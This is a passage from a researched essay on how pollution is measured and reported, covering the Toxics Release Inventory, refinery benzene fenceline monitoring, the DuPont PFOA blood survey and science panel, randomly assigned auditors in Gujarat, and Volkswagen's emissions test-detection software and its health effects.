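These figures made the register famous, but they can't show that publication caused the fall. Every covered plant had to start reporting at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which may also have reduced releases. Konar and Cohen's comparison within industries is better evidence, although companies with unexpectedly high figures in one year would tend to report lower ones later anyway. The reports may also have changed more than the pollution did. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* describes "paper changes", such as sending waste to another company, which removes it from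 a plant's own releases without reducing the amount produced.

Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, tested the reports in two ways. They compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations at the EPA's own air monitors, and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in the air. They also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural sets of figures the share beginning with the digit d follows Benford's law:

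share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the figures should therefore start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the digits more evenly. The monitor readings for lead and nitric acid followed the expected pattern but the companies' reports did not, which suggests that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for those two chemicals.

Other researchers have since applied the digit test more widely to the register and found no sign of general manipulation. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test is poor at detecting consistent bias. If every plant reported half its true releases, the first digits would still follow Benford's law.

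*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* concludes from such studies that the register has failed to reduce pollution, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. If the monitors do "not always" match the reported drops, they may match them some of the time. Without a comparison group, it is as hard to show that the register did nothing as to show that it worked. Still, the 58% is not a measurement of cleaner air.

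### Samplers at the refinery fence

In 2015 the EPA tried a different approach with oil refineries, which release benzene, a cause of leukaemia. Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA institutes fenceline monitoring in update of refining regulations* (2015) reported that refineries would have to place air monitors all the way around their sites, the first time the agency had required this. Companies would no longer be able to rely only on estimates of what left each tank and chimney.

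The samplers are cheap and simple. Benzene drifts into a small tube, without a pump, and sticks to the material inside. After two weeks the refinery sends the tubes to a laboratory and puts out new ones. It then makes this calculation:

Δc = highest reading on the fence − lowest reading on the fence

Subtracting the lowest reading is meant to remove benzene that the air already carried before reaching the refinery, for example from traffic. The refinery averages Δc over the past year, normally 26 two-week periods, and the action level for that average is 9 micrograms per cubic metre. A refinery that exceeds this level must find and correct the cause, though exceeding it is not a violation, according to the EPA's *Fenceline Monitoring Data Collection and Reporting*. Refineries report their results within 45 days of the end of each quarter, and the EPA publishes them after another 30 days of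 checks.

An annual average can hide a high reading from a single two-week period. Suppose Δc is 5 for twenty-five periods and 100 for one, perhaps because a seal failed. The average is (25 × 5 + 100) / 26, or about 8.7, so the refinery has no duty to investigate. The neighbours can see the 100 in the published data, but only months after they breathed the air.

Readings can also include benzene that the refinery did not release. In *Refinery fence-line monitoring to impact petrochemical operators*, Daves (2017) warned chemical companies next to refineries that the samplers would pick up their emissions too. Some refineries are allowed to subtract benzene from known outside sources. That is fair to the refinery, but the people living nearby breathe the benzene whoever released it. The refinery also runs the sampling itself, as the mine operator does. In *The EPA Should Enhance Oversight to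 Ensure that All Refineries Comply* (2023), the EPA Office of Inspector General called for closer supervision.

The early results are encouraging. E&E News' *Refinery monitoring for cancer-causing pollutant shows drop* reports counts by the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, showing 11 refineries above the action level at the end of 2021, nine at the end of 2022 and six of 115 at the end of 2023. In *Cancer-Causing Benzene Pollution from U.S. Refineries Down Significantly*, the group says the decline appears significant even after allowing for the subtractions. There was no comparison group here either, so other causes may have contributed. Still, the numbers come from air samples, so it is much harder to lower them only on paper.

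Measurement also revealed differences in benzene levels that refinery size did not explain well. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, reported that between 2018 and 2023, benzene levels at refinery fences in Texas and Louisiana were more than five times as high as in California and Washington.

Industry lawyers object to the EPA using fence readings to demand new equipment. Beveridge & Diamond's *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again* argues that "a fence is not an emissions point" and that the action level is not an emissions standard. A reading at the fence does not identify the leaking tank, but it is a much better proxy for what people outside the fence breathe than an estimate of what left the chimney.

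### Where both stood in 2026

In February 2026 the EPA added another PFAS chemical to the register, and its announcement (2026) presented this as a step towards transparency. Companies will file their first reports on the chemical in July 2027.

But pounds released are hard to interpret without an estimate of the harm they do to people. Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, reports that the EPA left cancer risk estimates out of its latest national air pollution data after including them for more than two decades, though it still releases the raw pollution figures. In 2023 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit group, used the risk estimates to map 23 sterilisation plants whose ethylene oxide raised the cancer risk nearby, and campaigners used the map to press for tighter limits. To repeat that work, somebody outside the agency would have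 to model how the gas spreads and how dangerous each dose is.

The refinery rule remains in force. The EPA issued an enforcement alert about it in September 2025, and Trinity Consultants' *EPA Continues Refinery Enforcement Push with New Benzene Fenceline Enforcement Alert* (2025) advised refineries that the agency was still willing to seek penalties.

The extension of fenceline monitoring to chemical plants is at risk. A 2024 rule required about 218 plants to start monitoring up to six pollutants, including ethylene oxide and vinyl chloride, at their fences in mid-2026. In March 2025 the Trump administration invited companies to ask for exemptions, according to Environmental Integrity Project's *Fenceline Monitoring Dashboard*. President Trump exempted 53 chemical plants that year and 20 more on 13 July 2026, two days before the first deadlines, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump Administration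 gives 20 more facilities a break from hazardous air pollution* (2026). Together these are about a third of the plants. The administration is also rewriting the rule, according to SEJ's *A Hard-Won Rule to Cut Chemical Plant Pollution Is Being Unraveled* (2026).

The White House's *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Promote American Chemical Manufacturing Security* gives the government's reason, which is that many of the testing and monitoring requirements rely on technology that is not practically available or not proven at scale. This may have some merit for gases that are hard to detect at very low concentrations, but it is difficult to accept for benzene, which refineries have been measuring at their fences and reporting since 2018.

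The EPA dropped a planned two-year delay to fence-line monitoring at 11 coke plants after two groups sued, according to SEJ's *EPA Drops Planned Delay in Fenceline Monitoring at Coke Plants*.

### Who used the figures

Residents were supposed to be the main readers of the register, but most had little use for a table of pounds released. Economists who tracked house prices near the plants found no significant change when reported releases fell, and could rule out a price rise of more than 0.5%. But Sanders found that households did revise their beliefs about local pollution when the register published additional data. Residents could do more once somebody had interpreted the figures for them. After ProPublica published its map of cancer risks, more than a thousand people living in or near the hot spots contacted the reporters. Residents circulated petitions, packed town halls and applied for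 grants to monitor the air, but they could not make a plant install an air sampler.

Investors could sell shares within hours, and did. But the fall in share prices was short-lived, and investors were protecting themselves against the cost of lawsuits and clean-ups. They had little reason to sell shares in a company whose pollution was legal and unlikely to end in court.

Journalists and campaign groups could compare thousands of plants, which no resident had the time to do. They could also embarrass a company into checking its own numbers, as happened with Boeing. This work depends on funding and interest that may not last. The Environmental Defense Fund ran Scorecard, a website that turned the register into local rankings, but has since closed it, and most other groups have closed similar projects.

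Regulators had powers that none of the others had, but the register gave them little to enforce. When the EPA penalises a company over its TRI reports, it is almost always for failing to file, since an estimate is very hard to prove wrong without a measurement. Oregon's regulators seldom consult the register. They require each plant to show its calculations, which the regulators then check, and that is how ProPublica established what Boeing had really released. Local campaigners had pushed the state to build its own database because they had given up on improving the federal one.

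## PFOA in Parkersburg: a blood survey and a jointly chosen science panel

DuPont's Washington Works chemical plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, began releasing PFOA in 1951, according to *A Study of Reverse Causation*. Congress did not add PFOA and other PFAS to the Toxics Release Inventory until December 2019, so a neighbour could have read the inventory for three decades without learning that the plant released PFOA.

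DuPont used PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), a PFAS compound it called C8, to make Teflon. The chemical spread through the air and the Ohio River into the drinking water of six districts in West Virginia and Ohio. Much of what scientists know about its effects on people comes from a blood survey and a panel of three epidemiologists. DuPont paid for both after residents sued.

### What the company's toxicologists found

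Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, analysed 39 internal documents from DuPont and 3M, which manufactured PFOA. Robert Bilott, the lawyer who sued DuPont, had obtained them through litigation. They record the following:

- In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that low doses of Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care".
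- By 1970 DuPont's laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested".
- In 1978 the company doctor found raised liver enzymes nearly four times as often in employees working near Teflon as in other employees. DuPont had two laboratories repeat the tests, adopted the wider of their two definitions of "normal", and concluded that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem.
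- Around 1980 DuPont asked exposed workers about their pregnancies. Of eight babies, two had birth defects affecting the eyes. The company moved women away from the chemical and told employees in 1981 that it knew of no evidence that C8 caused birth defects.
- In 1990 the laboratory linked C8 to testicular tumours in rats.

Bilott collected these documents to win a case, so they are not a fair sample of the companies' files. No single document proves that the neighbours were in danger, and two abnormal births out of eight could be a coincidence. But federal law required companies to tell the EPA about evidence of substantial risk, and the EPA could then have investigated. In 1991 DuPont still maintained that it had nothing to report. The EPA took action in 2004, and DuPont settled for $16.45 million, less than 2% of its yearly revenue from PFOA.

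The law was also weaker than it sounds. Cecot explains that the EPA generally does not require companies to produce toxicity data on industrial chemicals, and that companies must report only once they have reason to think a substance is harmful. A company that had never tested C8 on rats would therefore have had less to report than DuPont did.

### Three hundred cattle

In 1984 the Tennant family sold DuPont some farmland, which the company turned into a landfill for waste from the plant. Almost 300 of the family's cattle died. The Tennants sued in 1998, and DuPont had to hand over internal documents before the two sides settled confidentially in 2001.

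A farmer whose cattle died beside a new landfill could see that something was wrong and had good reason to suspect the landfill. His neighbours had much less evidence. Nobody can taste a few parts per billion of PFOA in water, high cholesterol has no symptoms, and kidney cancer has many other causes. Customers of the water utility in Lubeck, West Virginia, first heard of PFOA in 2000, when the utility told them it had detected the chemical and passed on DuPont's assurance that the company's exposure guidelines protected their health.

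### The settlement, step by step

Thirteen residents filed a class action in August 2001, blaming C8 for more than thirty diseases. No epidemiological study had linked C8 to any of these diseases. DuPont argued that the court should wait for state agencies to decide whether C8 made people ill. Most courts would have thrown the case out, Cecot writes, but a West Virginia judge certified the class in April 2002. The residents had different exposures and illnesses, but they all needed to know whether C8 could cause disease at all. The thirteen residents and their lawyers now represented tens of thousands of other people, most of whom had not chosen them.

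DuPont settled in November 2004 for $107 million, and the court approved the agreement the following February. It worked like this:

1. DuPont paid $70 million to the class, of which $20 million had to go to health and education projects. The two sides then agreed to distribute the money through a health survey of the whole class, the C8 Health Project.
2. DuPont paid for equipment to remove PFOA from the water in the six districts.
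3. The two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, to decide which diseases had a "probable link" to PFOA.
4. DuPont agreed in advance not to dispute, in lawsuits by class members, that PFOA could cause any disease the panel linked to it. It could still dispute that PFOA had caused a particular person's illness. Class members gave up their claims for any disease the panel did not link.
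5. If the panel found a link, DuPont would pay up to $235 million for medical monitoring, which means regular tests to catch disease early.

The fourth step gave the panel its power. Both sides had accepted the consequences before anyone knew the results, so neither could later hire experts to reopen the question of general causation.

### Taking the blood

Biomonitoring means measuring a substance in people's blood or tissue to find out how much they have absorbed. It suits PFOA because the body removes the chemical slowly. Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues (2009), in *The C8 Health Project*, give a half-life of about 3.5 years, so the share left t years after exposure stops is

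share = 0.5^(t / 3.5)

Someone who moved away ten years before the blood test would still have about 14% of the PFOA she left with. If the body cleared PFOA in a day or two, the test would have found none in her blood.

Brookmar, an independent company created to run the survey under court supervision, set up temporary offices in each water district and kept them open twelve hours a day. To qualify, people had to document that they had lived, worked or gone to school for at least a year where the water contained 0.05 parts per billion of PFOA or more. They received $150 for completing a health questionnaire and $250 for giving blood. In thirteen months 69,030 people enrolled, including roughly 80% of the districts' residents, though the method used for that estimate gives more than 100% for some age groups.

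The median participant had 28.2 nanograms of PFOA per millilitre of blood, compared with about 5 for Americans generally. In Little Hocking, Ohio, the worst affected district, the average was 228. Participants' levels of two other PFAS were also above the national average, but they followed a different pattern from PFOA, so these chemicals may have come from another source.

Brookmar caught a measurement error in the survey by sending duplicate blood samples to a second laboratory. For the first four months, the main laboratory's readings were about 30% higher than the second's. The main laboratory attributed this to faulty calibration samples and retested about 25,000 samples from frozen blood, and the new results were closer to the second laboratory's. The coal companies' dust samples had no such check because there was only one filter to weigh.

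Each participant received their own results by post. The judge sealed the full data set to protect their privacy, though the panel and researchers at West Virginia University could analyse it without names.

### From blood to six diseases

A blood sample from 2005 could not by itself show whether PFOA had caused illness. It provided little information about exposure in the 1970s, and the illness might have affected the PFOA level. For instance, if damaged kidneys clear PFOA more slowly, kidney disease would raise the level even if PFOA were harmless.

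The C8 Science Panel therefore estimated people's past exposure separately, as it explained in *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012). It started with the amounts of PFOA the plant had released and used wind, river and groundwater data to estimate how much had reached each water supply. It then used people's address histories to estimate their blood levels year by year, and for plant workers it added an estimate based on their jobs. This produced exposure histories for 32,254 adults, whom the panel had interviewed again about their health.

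The panel also checked people's reports against medical records and cancer registries. This made a large difference for some diseases, such as cervical cancer, where the panel confirmed only 22 of 383 reported cases and found that people had reported abnormal smear tests as cancer.

For each cancer, the panel divided people into four groups by total past exposure and compared their risk with that of the least exposed group. These are some of the results for confirmed cases:

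| Cancer | Confirmed cases | Lowest exposure | Second group | Third group | Highest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 113 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Testicular | 19 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Thyroid | 87 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Prostate | 458 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Breast | 581 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The panel found a probable link to PFOA for kidney and testicular cancer but not for thyroid cancer, even though the thyroid figures look worse than the kidney ones. The thyroid trend was statistically weaker, and neither animal experiments nor a separate study of cancer rates by area supported it. For kidney cancer, the panel also had a study of deaths among plant workers, in which the most exposed workers had the highest risk.

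The evidence for neither link was overwhelming. Kidney cancers diagnosed after the blood survey showed no clear trend with exposure. In the study by area, the group of Ohio residents with the highest estimated exposure had only six testicular cancers. The panel would have expected about five new testicular cancers after the survey but confirmed none, a result that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. If the panel could confirm only about three in five cases, as it did for this cancer overall, that probability is closer to 5%. The panel also examined 21 types of cancer in several ways each, so a few apparent links were bound to arise by chance. It acknowledged this and dismissed a rise in melanoma as probably due to chance.

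The settlement required the panel to decide whether a link between PFOA and a disease was "more likely than not" among class members, the usual standard in American civil courts. A cautious scientist might have called the kidney and testicular cancer results suggestive and asked for more data. Requiring 95% confidence would have protected DuPont from false alarms but harmed people who were really ill.

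By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions: high cholesterol, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, pregnancy-induced hypertension, kidney cancer and testicular cancer. It did not link PFOA to the other 19 cancers it evaluated, or to asthma or birth defects, which the residents had also blamed on the chemical. In 2017 DuPont settled the personal injury claims of more than 3,500 people for $670.7 million, or roughly $190,000 each.

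Later research has mostly strengthened the case against PFOA. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as a cause of cancer in 2023, according to The New Lede's *Chemical found widely in the environment causes cancer, global experts determine* (2023). But the agency relied mainly on animal experiments and biological mechanisms, and still considered the evidence from human cancer studies limited.

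### Monitoring people who are not yet ill

Medical monitoring is an attractive remedy for hidden harm because people can receive it before they have symptoms. A court usually sets up a fund to pay for the tests. But in 2005, by Cecot's count, only thirteen states and the District of Columbia allowed people with no present injury to claim it, and sixteen had rejected such claims.

Even where courts allow these claims, they typically require proof that the plaintiff will probably develop a disease and that early detection would help. Someone exposed to an unstudied chemical cannot prove either. The Parkersburg settlement avoided this problem by funding the research first and making the monitoring depend on the result.

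Cecot proposes turning that sequence into a legal right. If no reliable study of a substance exists, people exposed to it could sue for one, and the defendant would pay for a scientific panel. But studies are expensive, and some of the substances will turn out to be harmless. DuPont could afford the C8 study, which Cecot says cost $20 million. In another pollution case, the analysis cost $12 million and, by her account, drove the defendant, Tonawanda Coke, into bankruptcy. A bankrupt company can't pay for monitoring. Still, such a right would give companies a reason to study their chemicals.

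### Why it is hard to repeat

Several conditions made the Parkersburg study possible, and few communities have all of them. A court had forced DuPont to open its files, and the company was rich enough to pay for the research. The chemical stayed in the blood for years, and the water districts defined who had been exposed. Exposure also varied enormously between districts, so the panel could compare people who had absorbed different amounts. Without that variation, the comparison would have shown no pattern even if the chemical were very harmful.

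The process was also slow. The panel finished more than ten years after the class action began and 51 years after DuPont's toxicologist warned about PFOA's effects on rats' livers. The survey left out people who had already died, which the panel warned could bias its results.

The blood survey and the science panel both depended on one lawsuit. If the Tennants had raised fewer cattle, or the judge had ruled as most judges would have, the residents might still be relying on DuPont's assurances. The panel also studied only one chemical, PFOA, while Gaber and colleagues cite an EPA list of more than 12,000 PFAS.

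The settlement put filters on six water systems, but people elsewhere went on drinking PFAS. About 97% of Americans have the chemicals in their blood, according to federal figures cited by The New Lede. In 2023 a judge gave preliminary approval to settlements worth more than $13 billion between water suppliers and 3M, DuPont and related companies. The suppliers' claims concerned firefighting foam, which a study of one Teflon plant would never have identified as a source. The EPA had been developing a survey of the industries that discharge PFAS in their wastewater, but two former officials said the Trump administration had stalled it, according to PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (2026).

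### Who decides what is safe

In 2016 the EPA advised that drinking water should contain no more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA and PFOS, a related chemical. The advice was not enforceable, but in April 2024 the agency set legal limits of 4 parts per trillion for each. Water with 60 parts per trillion of PFOA was therefore within the federal advice in 2016 but had fifteen times the limit in 2024. The new limit is also less than a tenth of the concentration that people needed in their water to join the C8 Health Project.

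The 2024 rule also covers four other PFAS, with individual limits for three of them and a combined limit for mixtures. In May 2026 the EPA proposed to remove these limits and to let water systems request two more years, until 2031, to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS. Many systems need the time to test their water, build treatment plants and raise the money, according to EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for a small utility, but the extension would postpone protection for the people drinking the water.

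The case for removing the other limits is mainly procedural. The EPA told a federal appeals court that it had set them without following the required public comment procedures. In January 2026 the court declined to strike down the limits without a full hearing, and it heard arguments in September, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. Neither proposal was final by 21 November (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*).

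A larger dispute concerns the science behind such limits. In 1985 the EPA created the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), whose staff identified the hazards of chemicals and estimated how much harm different doses cause, the first two steps in the Red Book. They completed more than 500 assessments, which federal offices, states and other countries used to set limits. ProPublica reported that the EPA deliberately kept the programme separate from the offices that write regulations.

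On 27 April 2026 the agency's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, ended that separation. In a memo to senior staff, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026), he directed the offices that write regulations to conduct their own hazard assessments. He also told them to review past decisions that had relied on IRIS and encouraged outside bodies to do the same. Fotouhi did not forbid staff to use the old values, although some accounts describe the memo as an order to stop using IRIS. He promised to keep the values public but attached a disclaimer that they are not necessarily suitable for regulation.

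Fotouhi mainly objects that IRIS scientists made a cautious assumption at every step. Four assumptions that each overstate the danger threefold would together overstate it 81-fold (3⁴). His example is ethylene oxide, for which critics say the IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than levels that occur naturally in the body. However, the specific uncertainties he cites from a recent EPA proposal would change that value at most fivefold.

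He also argues that choosing a safety margin is partly a policy decision, which each office should make under its own laws. He is right that the choice is not purely scientific, and the EPA's pesticide office already does its own full assessments. But an office that writes a rule also has to defend that rule against lawsuits and lobbying, which gives the office a reason to prefer a hazard estimate that industry will accept. The three epidemiologists in Parkersburg, by contrast, did not have to decide what DuPont would pay.

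The head of the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, had called in February for the EPA to eliminate IRIS "once and for all", according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026). Before joining the government, Fotouhi was a lawyer whose clients included Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide. The EPA told ProPublica that he had met all his ethics obligations and that changing any standard would still require public participation. The National Academies, a more neutral critic that advises the government on science, faulted IRIS reports more than a decade ago for their length and lack of clarity, but later found "significant progress".

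IRIS scientists finished a report in April 2025 on PFNA, one of the four PFAS whose limits the EPA wants to remove. The agency had still not published the report when Fotouhi signed his memo a year later. Three weeks after the memo, the EPA proposed to drop the PFNA limit.

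## Pollution tests that misled: paid auditors in Gujarat and Volkswagen's diesel software

DuPont paid for the science panel in Parkersburg but could not choose its members alone. Factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, both chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Volkswagen did not have that control over the US government's emissions test, so it programmed its diesel cars to recognise the test and run cleaner during it. In both Gujarat and the US, the regulator had plenty of measurements, but people living near the factories and roads could not tell that the measurements were wrong.

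### Audits that cost less than the sampling

The Gujarat High Court introduced the audits in 1996, after government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. A plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

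The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But auditors who had to give up one plant still needed others to hire them, and a reputation for leniency helped.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the sampling. The board thought the reports were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board was not following up on them, but it lost the case.

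### A different way to hire auditors

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test another arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Random assignment put 233 of them in the new system and left 240 to hire their own auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
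2. A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. This covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" happened but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

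For each pollutant, the researchers scored accuracy like this:

score = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

They averaged the scores for six water measures and those for three air pollutants separately, then took the mean of the two averages. Averaging matters because a factory's pollution can change in ten days, so one mismatch proves little. The backchecks were frequent enough to worry a dishonest auditor. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who invented the figures for ten visits would have about a one in ten chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding a backcheck on all of them.

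Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and re-measured pollution under both systems.

### Readings just under the limit

The limit for particulates in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% met the limit, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges' backchecks found 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks did.

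The auditors reported fewer very low pollution readings than the colleges found in their backchecks, though nobody had a reason to hide low readings. Skipped sampling could explain this, because an auditor who took no samples could write down a number just under the limit for clean and dirty plants alike. Plants knew when an auditor was coming but not when a college was, so some may have run cleaner for the audit. That would have led an honest auditor to record less pollution than the backcheck, but it can't explain the missing low readings.

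With assigned auditors, the gap between the share of audit reports showing compliance and the share of backchecks showing it fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some misreporting continued. For particulates, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The limit was 30, and backcheck readings averaged 191 at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere.

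Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution was about half as large, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters and most stayed over the limit. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of its responses to plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those to plants less than 1.5 times over. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an accurate report.

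### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central pay and backchecks, because every plant in the new system got all three. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and backchecks would do little if plants could still reward lenient auditors by hiring them again.

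Accuracy pay began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. When it started, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at plants with assigned auditors, with no similar jump in the comparison group. The researchers had not randomised the timing, so something else could have caused the jump, but the timing suggests that accuracy pay contributed.

Some audit firms worked under both systems, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it, so the difference between the systems wasn't simply due to the new one attracting more honest firms. In Gujarat, at least, auditors became much more truthful when telling the truth no longer lost them business, although some researchers have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't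 be impartial even if they try.

### Can assignment work elsewhere?

Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books and the agencies that rate their bonds, and employers pay for the audits that New York City requires of hiring software. Coal companies even sample the dust in their mines themselves. The audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of.

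The usual arrangement may work better where a few well-known auditors dominate, because each has a reputation to lose. But rating agencies were in that position before the financial crisis, and their ratings were still unreliable. A better objection to random assignment is that an accountant needs time to learn a client's books, so assigning a new one every year would waste money. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases.

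The pool also needs funding. A regulator could charge each plant a fixed fee, so the polluter would still pay but could not choose its auditor. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant, including some of the cost of cutting pollution, and the benefit at $7,300. They warned that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

Assigning auditors may also fail if they can do other business with the organisations they audit. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines Chinese cities whose air monitors are run by outside firms that the cities did not choose. Pollution dropped noticeably around the time a city signed other contracts with the firm assigned to its monitors. This suggests that an auditor's independence also depends on what else it can sell to the organisation it audits. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and with more time plants or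 auditors might have found a similar way around it, such as colluding with the colleges.

### How a Volkswagen recognised a test

A company can still fool an independent examiner if it can recognise the test. In the standard emissions test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published speed profile. The main US city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11 miles (17.8 km). Publishing these details makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also lets the manufacturer program a car to recognise the test.

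Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, worked out Volkswagen's method from the software in the engine's control unit and its technical documentation. The version they describe in most detail worked as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. If they were within broad limits, which most ordinary starts also met, it assumed that a test was under way.
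2. It then tracked the time since the car had first passed a set speed, and the distance covered.
3. It compared the distance with up to seven pairs of curves, most of them closely matched to known tests. A drive still fitted a test if d_lower(t) ≤ d ≤ d_upper(t), where d is the distance and t the time.
4. Once the car had strayed outside every pair of curves at least once, the software switched to its settings for normal driving. A few other signs, such as the number of engine revolutions, could also trigger the switch.

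For example, a car that has gone 40 km in the first half hour has travelled more than twice as far as the city test allows, so it can't be on that test. A later version for the Passat, which *How they did it* dates to December 2014, also checked the angle of the steering wheel, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't turn corners.

Volkswagen's software treated every drive as a test until the evidence ruled that out, because missing a real test might get the company caught. If it misclassified an ordinary drive as a test, the car merely ran cleaner for a while.

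Volkswagen had practical reasons to turn the emissions controls down. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. But this process also produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, but it had to last 120,000.

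Contag and colleagues analysed 926 versions of engine software spanning eight years and found possible cheating code in 406 of them. They found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the control unit, had written the code and that Volkswagen had activated it. They also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X that cut back one of the pollution controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test.

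General Motors had used a similar trick before Volkswagen. From 1991 to 1995, it sold Cadillacs that ran with a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, and so emitted too much carbon monoxide. The official test was done with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

### Measuring on the road

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the exhaust of Volkswagen diesels driven on ordinary roads. The cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than they had in the laboratory. The EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

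By then the cars had been on American roads for about seven years. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number in the United States at about 590,000, some emitting up to 40 times the legal limit. *Beyond a One-Time Scandal* (Schmidt, 2016) reports an estimated 11 million worldwide, mostly in Europe. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

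### The people who breathed the exhaust

Volkswagen advertised the cars as "clean diesel", so people who saw more of them on their street had no reason to worry. In *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, Alexander and Schwandt (2019) used the spread of these cars, and similar ones from Fiat Chrysler, to estimate how the exhaust affected children's health. They compared changes in air quality and births across US counties where the number of cars rigged to pass emissions tests grew at different rates.

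For each additional car with the cheating software per 1,000 cars, fine particles in the air rose by 2.0% and the rate of low birth weight by 1.9%. In the five states with suitable data, young children's emergency visits for asthma rose by 8%. The published version by Alexander and Schwandt (2022) also reports a 1.7% rise in infant mortality. They estimated that the cars caused 38,611 additional babies to be born underweight between 2008 and 2015.

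One diesel with the cheating software per thousand cars could plausibly raise pollution and low birth weight, because a single one could emit as much nitrogen oxide as 150 petrol cars. Emissions measured at the tailpipe implied a rise in fine particles of between 0.2% and 6%. Alexander and Schwandt also checked the petrol versions of the same models, which appealed to similar buyers but did not have the software. Counties with more of these petrol cars had no increase in pollution or low birth weight. This is good evidence that the diesels, rather than the kind of people who bought them, caused the increases.

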